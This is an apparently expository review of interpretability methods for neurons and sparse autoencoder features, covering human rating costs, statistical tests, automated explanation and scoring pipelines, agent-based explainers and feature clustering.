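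A small random sample doesn't work for rare concepts. If lizards appear in 50 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 will usually contain none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which over-represents the images that contribute most to the correlation, mainly those that activate the neuron strongly and contain the concept. Since they don't know in advance which images contain the concept, they estimate this roughly with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase.

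The calculation then corrects for the uneven sampling. An image that is 100 times as likely to be sampled as in a random draw counts for one hundredth as much. This method reached a similar error with about 30 times fewer labels. Sampling by activation alone, without SigLIP, did less well but clearly better than random sampling.

The other problem is rater error. With a 13% error rate and only 50 lizard images in 50,000, a single rater who labelled everything would mark about 43 real lizards and 6,500 images with no lizard. Oikarinen and colleagues handle this with Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the prior probability that the concept is present, $\eta$ is the error rate, and *s* of *m* raters say yes, then

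$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi (1-\eta)^s \eta^{m-s}}{\pi (1-\eta)^s \eta^{m-s} + (1-\pi)\, \eta^s (1-\eta)^{m-s}}$$

With a prior of 1% and an error rate of 13%, one rater's yes raises the probability that the concept is present to only 6%. Two yeses out of two raise it to 31%, and three out of three to 75%. A majority vote would count the concept as present in all three cases. Oikarinen and colleagues got the best results by using SigLIP's estimate as the prior for each image. If that estimate is 50%, two yeses raise the probability to 98%. This method needed about a fifth as many ratings as the others for the same accuracy.

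Together, the two methods cut the cost by a factor of about 150. In the main study, two people rated each of 90 images per explanation. At six cents for every 15 ratings, checking an explanation cost 72 cents. Checking 1,000 explanations of 200 neurons therefore cost 720 dollars, compared with an estimated 108,000 dollars without the two methods. The expected error in each correlation was about 12%. At the same price, checking one explanation for each feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would cost about 11,800 dollars, excluding the work of writing the explanations.

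Using SigLIP to fill in for missing human ratings may favour explanations produced with SigLIP, and the highest-scoring explanations in the study came from such a method. For the ResNet-50 neurons, that method led the runner-up by 0.029 with SigLIP's prior and by 0.021 with a uniform prior. The second lead is small compared with the standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013. The study is still informative about the general quality of the explanations, since even the winning method had an average correlation of only 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

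### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

All these studies fixed the number of ratings in advance. A clear feature may need only a few, but a researcher can't keep checking the results and stop when they look good, because chance alone will eventually produce a good-looking result. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem.

Many such tests use e-values. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) defines an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis (the claim that there is no effect) is true. In that case, the chance of getting an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. An e-process is updated as data arrive and keeps this guarantee whenever the researcher decides to stop.

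For example, in the two-choice task that Zimmermann and colleagues gave their crowd workers, the null hypothesis is that people are guessing. The score starts at 1. Each correct answer multiplies it by 1.6, each wrong one multiplies it by 0.4, and the test stops when the score reaches 20. A guesser is right half the time, so the expected multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1 and the score doesn't grow on average. Seven correct answers in a row take it past 20, to about 27. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the test needs around 17 answers on average, whereas the original study collected 30. But the test establishes only that people do better than chance, and estimating their accuracy would take more answers.

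In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera uses e-processes to test whether a model needs a feature for a task. Each trial compares the model's behaviour with and without the feature. A 5% error rate applied to 16,384 irrelevant features would produce about 800 false positives, so Khera uses a procedure called e-BH to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted features that are false. With *K* candidates and a target rate of $\alpha$, e-BH accepts the largest set of *k* features in which every e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$. For example, with 89 candidates and a 5% target, accepting six features requires each to have an e-value of at least about 297.

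Khera accepted six of 89 candidates in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. Khera also tried knockoffs, the method in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which compares each feature with a synthetic imitation. Using this method on the same data, Khera accepted none of the candidates.

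A person could then study six features instead of 89, but the other 83 may still be relevant. In Khera's synthetic test, the procedure recovered features in proportion to the size of their effects, so it probably misses weak ones. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) reports that a related betting method reduced the work of certifying interpretability experiments by a factor of 10 to 30. Both studies stop computer experiments early, and how much human rating time such rules would save is untested.

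### Rare features and the choice of ranking

The most serious objection to choosing features by importance is that reviewers can miss rare but harmful ones. Suppose a feature adds 50 to a class's score on one image in 1,000 and is otherwise inactive. Its average contribution is 0.05, so it ranks below a feature that adds 0.1 on every image, even though the rare feature may determine the classification whenever it is active.

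The usual reply is that researchers can choose the ranking to suit their question. To study errors, they can rank features by how well they predict the classifier's mistakes, as Singla and other colleagues did in earlier work. Singla and Feizi dropped that ranking because it misses cases where the classifier gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Movva, Peng and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start from an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and interpret only the features that predict it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks features by their association with a chosen physical concept, then tests the candidates again on separate data. The second test matters because the best match among thousands of features may be a coincidence.

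Choosing features carelessly wastes the reviewers' time. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), ranking features by how often they were active returned ones that were nearly always on, and the top token for every one was "the".

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that association can also be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes a feature. In one example, a language model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature by setting it to zero barely changed this, while removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo, Li and Chen chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but their broader results agree with it. Among removals that had any effect, gradient estimates predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases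 across four models, while predictions from association were right in only 17–35%. A ranking by estimated effect, like the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, is the better choice for deciding which features to remove.

So the reply works well when researchers know what they are worried about, or have data in which the problem occurs. The professor and nurse experiment didn't require anyone to name gender as the problem in advance, but its biographies contained signs of gender. If a feature is active only on a trigger phrase that never appears in the data, its measured effect is zero on every input, and any ranking based on those data will place it at the bottom. Reviewing a random sample of low-ranked features is a sensible precaution, but a random 300 from a dictionary of 16,384 would have less than a 2% chance of including that feature.

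## Having language models write and score the explanations

Language models may be cheap enough to review every feature, which would remove the need to choose among them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that an open language model can write explanations for a million SAE features for 200 dollars, or 0.02 cents each. Running two tests of each explanation, on 100 texts per test, adds about 1.3 cents. Explaining and testing a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about 210 dollars, and a million features about 13,000 dollars, compared with roughly two million dollars in wages for crowd judging alone.

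The low price also allows broader tests. People tend to read only a feature's strongest examples, because weak activations and inactive texts take just as long to read. A program can draw texts from the whole range of activations, give the scorer the same instructions for every feature, and repeat the test whenever somebody retrains the dictionary. Since every feature gets a score, researchers can sort the dictionary by score and focus on the explanations that fail. On several tests so far, explanations written by people have scored no higher than those written by language models.

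### From labelled images to GPT-4

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, labels the units of an image classifier without a language model. It uses images in which people have marked objects, parts and materials. For each unit, it finds the regions where the activation exceeds a threshold, compares them with the marked regions for every label, and keeps the label that fits best. One standard measure of fit is the Jaccard index, which divides the area that two sets of regions share by the area they cover together. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, the label "grass" covers 80, and the two share 60, the index is 60/120, or 0.5.

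Researchers have to fix the list of labels in advance, so the method can't report anything they didn't think of. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues replaced the list with free-form descriptions. They showed crowd workers the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. Three workers described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, and the researchers trained an image captioner on the answers. Their system, MILAN, uses it to describe new units.

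The phrase that a captioner finds most probable is often a vague one that would suit many units. MILAN corrects for this by ranking candidate descriptions with

$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where *E* is the unit's set of images, $p(d \mid E)$ is the captioner's probability for description *d*, and $p(d)$ is the probability of that description for any unit at all. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.2. To take invented numbers, suppose the captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.06, while their probabilities across all units are 0.05 and 0.0005. The scores are then −1.70 and −1.29, so the more specific description wins.

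On four networks left out of its training data, MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than Network Dissection's labels were. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, while Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN made some odd mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. People also had to write 60,000 descriptions first, so it saved less labour than it might seem.

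General-purpose language models removed the need for that training data. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and found the five that activated each neuron most. They then gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron.

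To score a description, the researchers gave it to GPT-4 along with new excerpts but without the activations. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction is an average weighted by GPT-4's probability for each number:

$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{v=0}^{10} v \, P(v \mid \text{explanation, text})$$

If GPT-4 gives the answer 0 a probability of 70% and the answer 8 a probability of 30%, the predicted activation is 2.4. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

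Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement of the study reports that just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. The average score was 0.151, according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Even the high scores should be treated with some caution, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found frequent errors in the most confident explanations.

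Polysemantic neurons probably account for much of this, but the prompt may also have contributed. The original format puts a number after every token, which makes the text hard to follow and four times as long. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) instead gave the explainer the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the average simulation score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers also rated explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5.

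The new prompt format made no clear difference when GPT-4 wrote the explanations, so the prompt can't be the reason Bills and colleagues got such low scores. But an explanation with a low simulation score can still look right to a person. Lee and colleagues rated GPT-4's explanations of relatively interpretable neurons about 4.4 out of 5, although the average simulation score for those neurons was only about 0.23.

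### Collecting the evidence and writing the explanation

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the first version of its own pipeline in July 2024. Paulo and colleagues describe a later version, which explains SAE features, relies mainly on open models, and tests explanations with methods that need less compute than simulation.

The pipeline starts by recording when each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through the model in passages of 256 tokens. This step determines which features can get an explanation. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% never activated on this sample and 30% activated no more than 200 times. The share that never activated was 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, and 1% with short passages from a text collection closer to the training data.

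So a machine reviewer can still miss a feature whose rare trigger phrase never occurs in the sample.

For every feature with enough activity, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives 40 passages of 32 tokens and writes a short description of the patterns in them. Markers surround the activating tokens, and a list of their activations follows each passage. Passages this short can't show what activates a feature that depends on text several paragraphs back, and Paulo and colleagues leave such features to future work. Using 40 passages instead of 10 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and using 60 brought no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step slowed it down without clearly improving the explanations.

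The explanation also depends on which passages the explainer sees. One feature responds to the word "buffer" and, more weakly, to "buff" and "Buffy". When the explainer saw only the top-activating examples, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, and the explanation got a detection score of 0.74. When it saw examples from the full range of activations, it also picked up "buff" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.93.

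For a feature that responds to food and leftovers, the top examples led to a good explanation that scored 0.89. A wider sample, with examples from every part of the feature's activation range, led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Overall, though, wider samples did slightly better, with a median detection score of 0.74 compared with 0.72 for top examples only.

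### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the scorer has to predict the feature's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that it also puts too much emphasis on how strongly a feature is active. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so an explanation mainly has to convey when the feature is active.

Detection tests this directly. The scorer receives the explanation and five texts in random order, and answers 1 for each text that should activate the feature and 0 for the others. In the main experiments, every feature had 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 texts on which it was inactive. With equal numbers of both, the detection score is

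$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts marked 1}}{100} + \frac{\text{inactive texts marked 0}}{100}\right)$$

and guessing gives 0.5.

EleutherAI uses a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't", to show how an explanation can be too broad or too narrow. The table shows how three explanations of this feature do on detection, first with random inactive texts and then with inactive texts that all contain "stop" in another phrase, such as "bus stop". All the counts are invented.

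| Explanation | Activating texts marked 1 | Random inactive texts marked 0 | Score | Inactive "stop" texts marked 0 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stop" after "don't" | 70 | 99 | 0.845 | 98 | 0.84 |
| "stop" | 99 | 99 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.52 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 97 | 99 | 0.98 | 97 | 0.97 |

With random texts, the overly broad explanation gets the highest score, because hardly any of them contain "stop" and the scorer has few chances to be wrong. The harder texts show that it is too broad. Paulo and colleagues recognise this weakness of random texts, which gets worse as larger dictionaries produce narrower features. They suggest taking the inactive texts from features with similar directions, but their main scores use random texts.

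In one test in EleutherAI's first version, a language model read an explanation and wrote ten texts that ought to activate the feature, so the result didn't depend on the choice of inactive texts. For a significant fraction of explanations, the texts didn't activate it. These explanations may have left out an essential part of the context, but the model may also have written poor examples.

Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens rather than whole texts. Some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In the wrongly marked texts, the marks are on randomly chosen tokens that don't activate it. Fuzzing resembles simulation because the scorer has to check particular words, and the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.44 for detection and simulation.

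An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. The pipeline described one Gemma feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in formal writing. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection because most English texts contain such a verb, so the explanation gives little idea of which texts activate the feature. Another explanation, for web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation. It is easier to tell a marked web address from a marked ordinary word than to predict which part of the address activates the feature.

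### Surprisal, embedding and intervention

The next two scores don't ask the scorer for a yes or no. Surprisal scoring measures whether the explanation makes a text easier for a language model to predict. For a text *x* and an explanation *z*, the information value is

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". A correct explanation about banking should make texts about banks more predictable and leave other texts roughly as they were. The score is the probability that a random activating text $x^+$ has a higher value than a random inactive one $x^-$:

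$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(v(x^+) > v(x^-)\big)$$

A score of 0.5 means that the explanation doesn't help at all, and 1 means that it separates the two groups perfectly.

Embedding scoring uses the same final formula, but $v(x)$ is the similarity between the explanation and the text. To measure it, a small model turns each into a list of numbers and the cosine of the angle between the two lists is computed. This is the cheapest of the scores, at about 0.05 cents per feature, but it can miss features tied to one small word. For example, an explanation about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out the word "plus". It scored only 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about installation costs has little in common with a description of conjunctions.

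All four scores are based on the inputs that activate a feature, so they can underrate output-centric features. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features, they instead give the explainer ten prompts and, for each, the tokens whose probability rises most when they increase the feature's activation. The explainer then describes what the feature promotes.

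To score that description, the researchers have the model continue 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature increased. A scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, then calculates how probable the description is after each continuation. The intervention score is the average gain:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

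Here *x* is a prompt, *i* is a continuation with the intervention, and *g* is an ordinary continuation. If the description's log-probability averaged −6 with the intervention and −9 without it, *S* would be 3.

A strong enough push can make any feature look interpretable, because the model then produces the same words every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention, averaged over prompts:

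$$\sigma(I) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_I(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

An intervention's strength is zero if it leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the probabilities with and without the intervention move apart. At equal strength, real features scored higher than random directions, and features' own explanations scored higher than explanations from other features. Intervention scores also tended to be slightly higher for features with low fuzzing scores. So some features that look uninterpretable from their activating texts have an effect on the output that is easy to describe.

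A language model isn't always necessary for this kind of review. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's internal state into next-token scores, which shows how much the feature promotes each token in the vocabulary. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, the model represents those tokens similarly, and a few tokens dominate the result. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met these criteria.

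Llama 3 70B, used as a blind judge, largely agreed with this classification (Cohen's kappa was 0.83). The method needs no sample text, so it could flag a feature whose trigger phrase never occurs in the data, as long as the feature promotes a recognisable group of tokens. It doesn't explain features that do something else, such as directing the model's attention to an earlier word.

### Costs and scores

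Paulo and colleagues give prices for two scorers, the open Llama 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table converts these prices to cents per feature. All the scoring prices are for 100 texts and fall in proportion if researchers use fewer.

| Task | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing one explanation | 0.02 | |
| Detection | 0.59 | 5.5 |
| Fuzzing | 0.68 | 6.2 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 3.6 | 31.5 |
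| Simulation, one token at a time | 18.7 | 219 |

Testing an explanation costs about 30 times as much as writing it, even with the cheaper scorer. The all-at-once version of simulation needs a model's internal token probabilities, which companies that sell the strongest models often don't provide. Claude gives higher simulation scores than Llama but similar detection and fuzzing scores, so there is little reason to pay for Claude on those two tests. The main experiments used 200 texts per feature, which would roughly double the prices for detection and fuzzing.

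The next table gives median scores for several sets of features and neurons. The random explanations provide a baseline.

| What the pipeline explained | Fuzzing | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
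| Llama 3.1 8B neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The typical explanation of a Gemma feature scores roughly halfway between guessing and perfect. A quarter of the explanations for the larger Gemma dictionary scored below 0.63 on detection, and some would be nearly useless. The scores support the common choice of SAE features over neurons, and larger dictionaries did better than smaller ones. But features in larger dictionaries are often narrower, which makes random inactive texts easier to reject, so part of that improvement may come from an easier test.

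Explanations written by people for 100 features scored no better than Llama 70B's on fuzzing (a median of 0.75 compared with 0.76) or detection (0.74 for both). They did better on simulation, with 0.36 compared with 0.29. Llama 8B scored 0.70 on both fuzzing and detection, so the explainer has to be reasonably capable, but Claude had no clear advantage over Llama 70B.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. People read at least five texts for each explanation and rated how well it fitted, from 1 for unrelated to 4 for a description of the activating tokens. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Surprisal and embedding were much lower, at 0.34 and 0.32. Those two can help filter out poor explanations quickly, but fuzzing and detection are better evidence about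 any particular explanation.

### Writing many explanations and keeping the best

The EleutherAI pipeline writes one explanation per feature, so the quality of that explanation depends a lot on chance. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, generate many explanations for each feature and keep the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, five explanations scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best explanation was that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst mentioned technical information and official documents.

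Scoring so many attempts with a large simulator would take a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues trained a small one, with 8 billion parameters, to predict activations from an explanation. They also trained the explainer. They had GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, write 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The untrained explainer would need about 150 attempts to match the score the trained one reaches with 50.

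They then used the trained explainer on all 458,752 neurons in the model, with 25 attempts for each. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, and each direction got its own explanation. Writing the explanations cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, a total of 4.6 cents per neuron.

For a human comparison, four experts each described several neurons, and the one with the highest scores went on to describe 100. This expert, one of the researchers, could test each description with the simulator and revise it, and spent 3.6 minutes per neuron. On new text, the machine's explanations scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The machine's explanations scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

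That lead somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. The machine had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made three on average. The simulator had also trained on explanations like the machine's, so it may have learned to make good predictions from phrases that would mean little to a person. When Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training, the lead shrank, with the machine scoring 0.38 and the expert 0.34. So the machine matched a skilled person at writing explanations that a language model can use, with far less labour. At the expert's pace, describing one direction of every neuron would take about 27,500 hours.

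Each neuron's score also comes mostly from top-activating text, because 20 of the 25 passages used to calculate it were the neuron's strongest examples. Choi and colleagues found neurons that had explanations about the Bible but were active on texts with no biblical content. They had examined these neurons to find out why the model makes certain mistakes, and weaker activations can matter most in that kind of work.

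### Replacing the judges of image units

An image-similarity model can take over the picture-matching task that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave to crowd workers in 2023, though a language model can't easily do so. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used DreamSim, a model built to agree with human judgements of similarity. Their method automates only the judging, so it measures how easy a unit is to understand but doesn't produce an explanation.

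The task is the same as before. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the reference images from the top and bottom of the unit's range, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the corresponding query images. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity between a query and the images in a set, then

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

is large when the query looks more like the strongly activating images. The probability of a correct choice is

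$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of queries. The researchers used 5% of the units with human scores to set $\alpha$, the only value they fitted.

Machine scores closely matched human scores, with a correlation of 0.98 for averages over whole models and 0.80 for individual units. The researchers estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82 for individual units, because the human scores are noisy.

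The researchers also tested the measure on units that nobody had judged. For each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 crowd workers did the matching task. The workers found the high-scoring units easiest and the low-scoring units hardest, with randomly chosen units in between. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers made the prediction before collecting the answers.

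By automating the scoring, researchers were able to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimated that using crowd workers would have cost over a billion dollars. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have units that were harder to interpret. A comparison of nine models could hardly have established this pattern.

The measure also shares the original task's main weakness. Its query images come from the extremes of each unit's range, so a high machine score doesn't show that anyone would understand the unit's ordinary behaviour. A similarity model may also score units too low when they respond to an abstract property shared by images that look very different.

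### Agents that run their own experiments

All the methods described so far use a fixed set of examples. A person who is unsure about a feature would try new inputs, as Templeton and colleagues did with the feature for errors in code. MAIA, a system from a group led by Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann, automates this for image models. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, MAIA starts with a question about a neuron and uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, to plan experiments. It can create or edit images, measure the neuron's response, and choose the next experiment based on the result.

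*From Input to Output* (September 2026) introduces DAFI, a similar agent for SAE features. DAFI writes three descriptions of each feature: one of the inputs that activate it, one of its effect on the output, and one of how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". A label that mentioned only cats or only affection would be incomplete.

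To test the input description, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature, as well as closely related texts that should not. Act is the share of the first group that activates it, and Bnd is the share of the second group that doesn't. The input score is their harmonic mean:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Act} \cdot \text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}}$$

With an Act of 0.9 and a Bnd of 0.5, the score is 0.64. This is below the ordinary average of 0.7 because the harmonic mean lowers the score of a description that does well on only one part. This test is harder than detection with random texts because it uses closely related ones. The explanation "stop" would probably fail it for the "don't stop" feature.

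The output score is the share of the feature's positive effect that falls on tokens the description covers, minus a penalty for tokens the description covers but the feature suppresses. A language model rates the connection between input and output from 1 to 5. These results determine which description DAFI revises and what it tries next, for up to ten rounds.

The researchers compared DAFI with three alternatives. SAGE is another agent, but it describes only inputs. Token Change describes only outputs, based on which tokens an intervention promotes. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent. Because of its cost, they tested it on 25 features, compared with 100 for each of the other methods.

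| Method | Input score | Output score | Connection (1 to 5) | Tokens per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 78.3% | | | 796,000 |
| Token Change | | 27.8% | | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 758,000 |

DAFI scored highest on outputs and came close to the unlimited version of Claude Code on inputs, using about a seventeenth of the tokens. The comparison favours DAFI somewhat, because it revises its descriptions until they do well on these same scores, while Token Change doesn't revise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model that runs DAFI, also judged the descriptions. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same descriptions, its pass or fail decisions matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 87.1% of the time for outputs and 80.4% of the time for connections.

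Among the features with reliable descriptions of both inputs and outputs, 70.7% had an input meaning that differed from their output meaning. Most explanations in the EleutherAI and Transluce catalogues describe only inputs. If the 70.7% figure holds more widely, those explanations could be accurate but still be a poor guide to what happens when someone increases or removes a feature.

DAFI can save successful revisions as instructions for later features. On features it had not worked on before, these instructions raised the share that passed all three tests from 58% to 92%. It can also search for activating inputs without a large sample of text, by putting every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The {token}". After revision, input scores reached 88.5% with this method, compared with 91.4% when DAFI started from examples in an existing collection. A template with one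 changing word can find a feature that responds to a rare name, but it would probably miss one that needs a whole phrase.

DAFI uses about 20 times as many tokens per feature as detection and fuzzing combined. At the price per token that Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 70B, that would cost about 26 cents per feature, or $4,200 for a dictionary of 16,384 features. A million features would cost about $260,000, so researchers who want to cover a whole model would have to save the agent for features that the cheaper pipeline explains badly.

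## Grouping similar features across a whole model

Many features in a dictionary are closely related, and reviewers would have far less to do if they could review related features together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when researchers double the size of a dictionary, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest largely overlap with features in the smaller one. For example, a reviewer who has explained a feature for commas will learn little from reviewing the feature for question marks separately.

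Grouping could also improve the review, because a reviewer who sees the base64 feature next to a similar feature for digits can explain why the first one doesn't fire on digits.

Suppose an algorithm sorts a dictionary of 16,384 features into 500 clusters of about 33 features each. A reviewer writes one label per cluster and checks it against five random members. That takes 500 × 6 = 3,000 inspections instead of 16,384. At five minutes each, the work falls from about 1,365 hours to 250.

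The saving comes with a risk. If a fifth of a large cluster doesn't belong there, the chance that five random members all look right is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

so the reviewer misses the problem a third of the time. Checking 14 members would lower that to about 4%, but the total rises to 7,500 inspections and the saving shrinks to a factor of 2.2. A single misplaced feature is much harder to catch. In a cluster of 33, five random checks miss it 85% of the time. The method therefore needs clusters with few misfits, and that depends on how the algorithm measures similarity.

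### What makes two features similar

The cheapest measure compares the directions of two features in the decoder. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the directions, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\| \, \|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It requires no text and no explanations.

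It is hard to decide how high the cosine similarity between two features must be to group them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, took features from a dictionary of 1,536 and added them one at a time to a dictionary of 768 for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Features with closer matches tended to make it worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. For two dictionaries from Google's Gemma collection, the researchers set the threshold at 0.4. They chose both values through exploratory analysis.

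The choice of cosine threshold changes the clusters even in a simple case. Suppose the direction for commas is the sum of a "punctuation" part and a "comma" part, and the direction for question marks is the sum of the same "punctuation" part and a "question mark" part. If all three parts are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two features is 0.5, so they share a cluster at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.7.

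Another measure compares the inputs that activate each feature. The Jaccard index can be used here too, dividing the number of tokens that activate both features by the number that activate either. A feature for commas and a feature for question marks score zero because no token is both, even though the features are clearly related. Counting passages instead of tokens would group them, but it would also group features whose only connection is that they activate in the same articles, such as one for bridges and one for fog.

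Comparing the wording of explanations would probably group the two punctuation features correctly, as long as the explainer described both in similar terms. But every mistake in the explanations would carry over into the comparison. The groups also depend on whether the explanations describe inputs or outputs. The cat feature that promotes "cute" would be grouped with other animal features if its explanation described its input, but with features for affectionate words if it described its output. A feature's effects can also vary with context, which is why some researchers group features into supernodes for one prompt at a time.

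With any of these measures, a feature may belong in more than one group. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of inputs and look for the units that are active on all of them. In their illustration, three units respond to "tiger", and one of them also responds to "car". An algorithm that places every unit in exactly one cluster would group that unit with the other tiger units and give it a label that is wrong for much of its activity.

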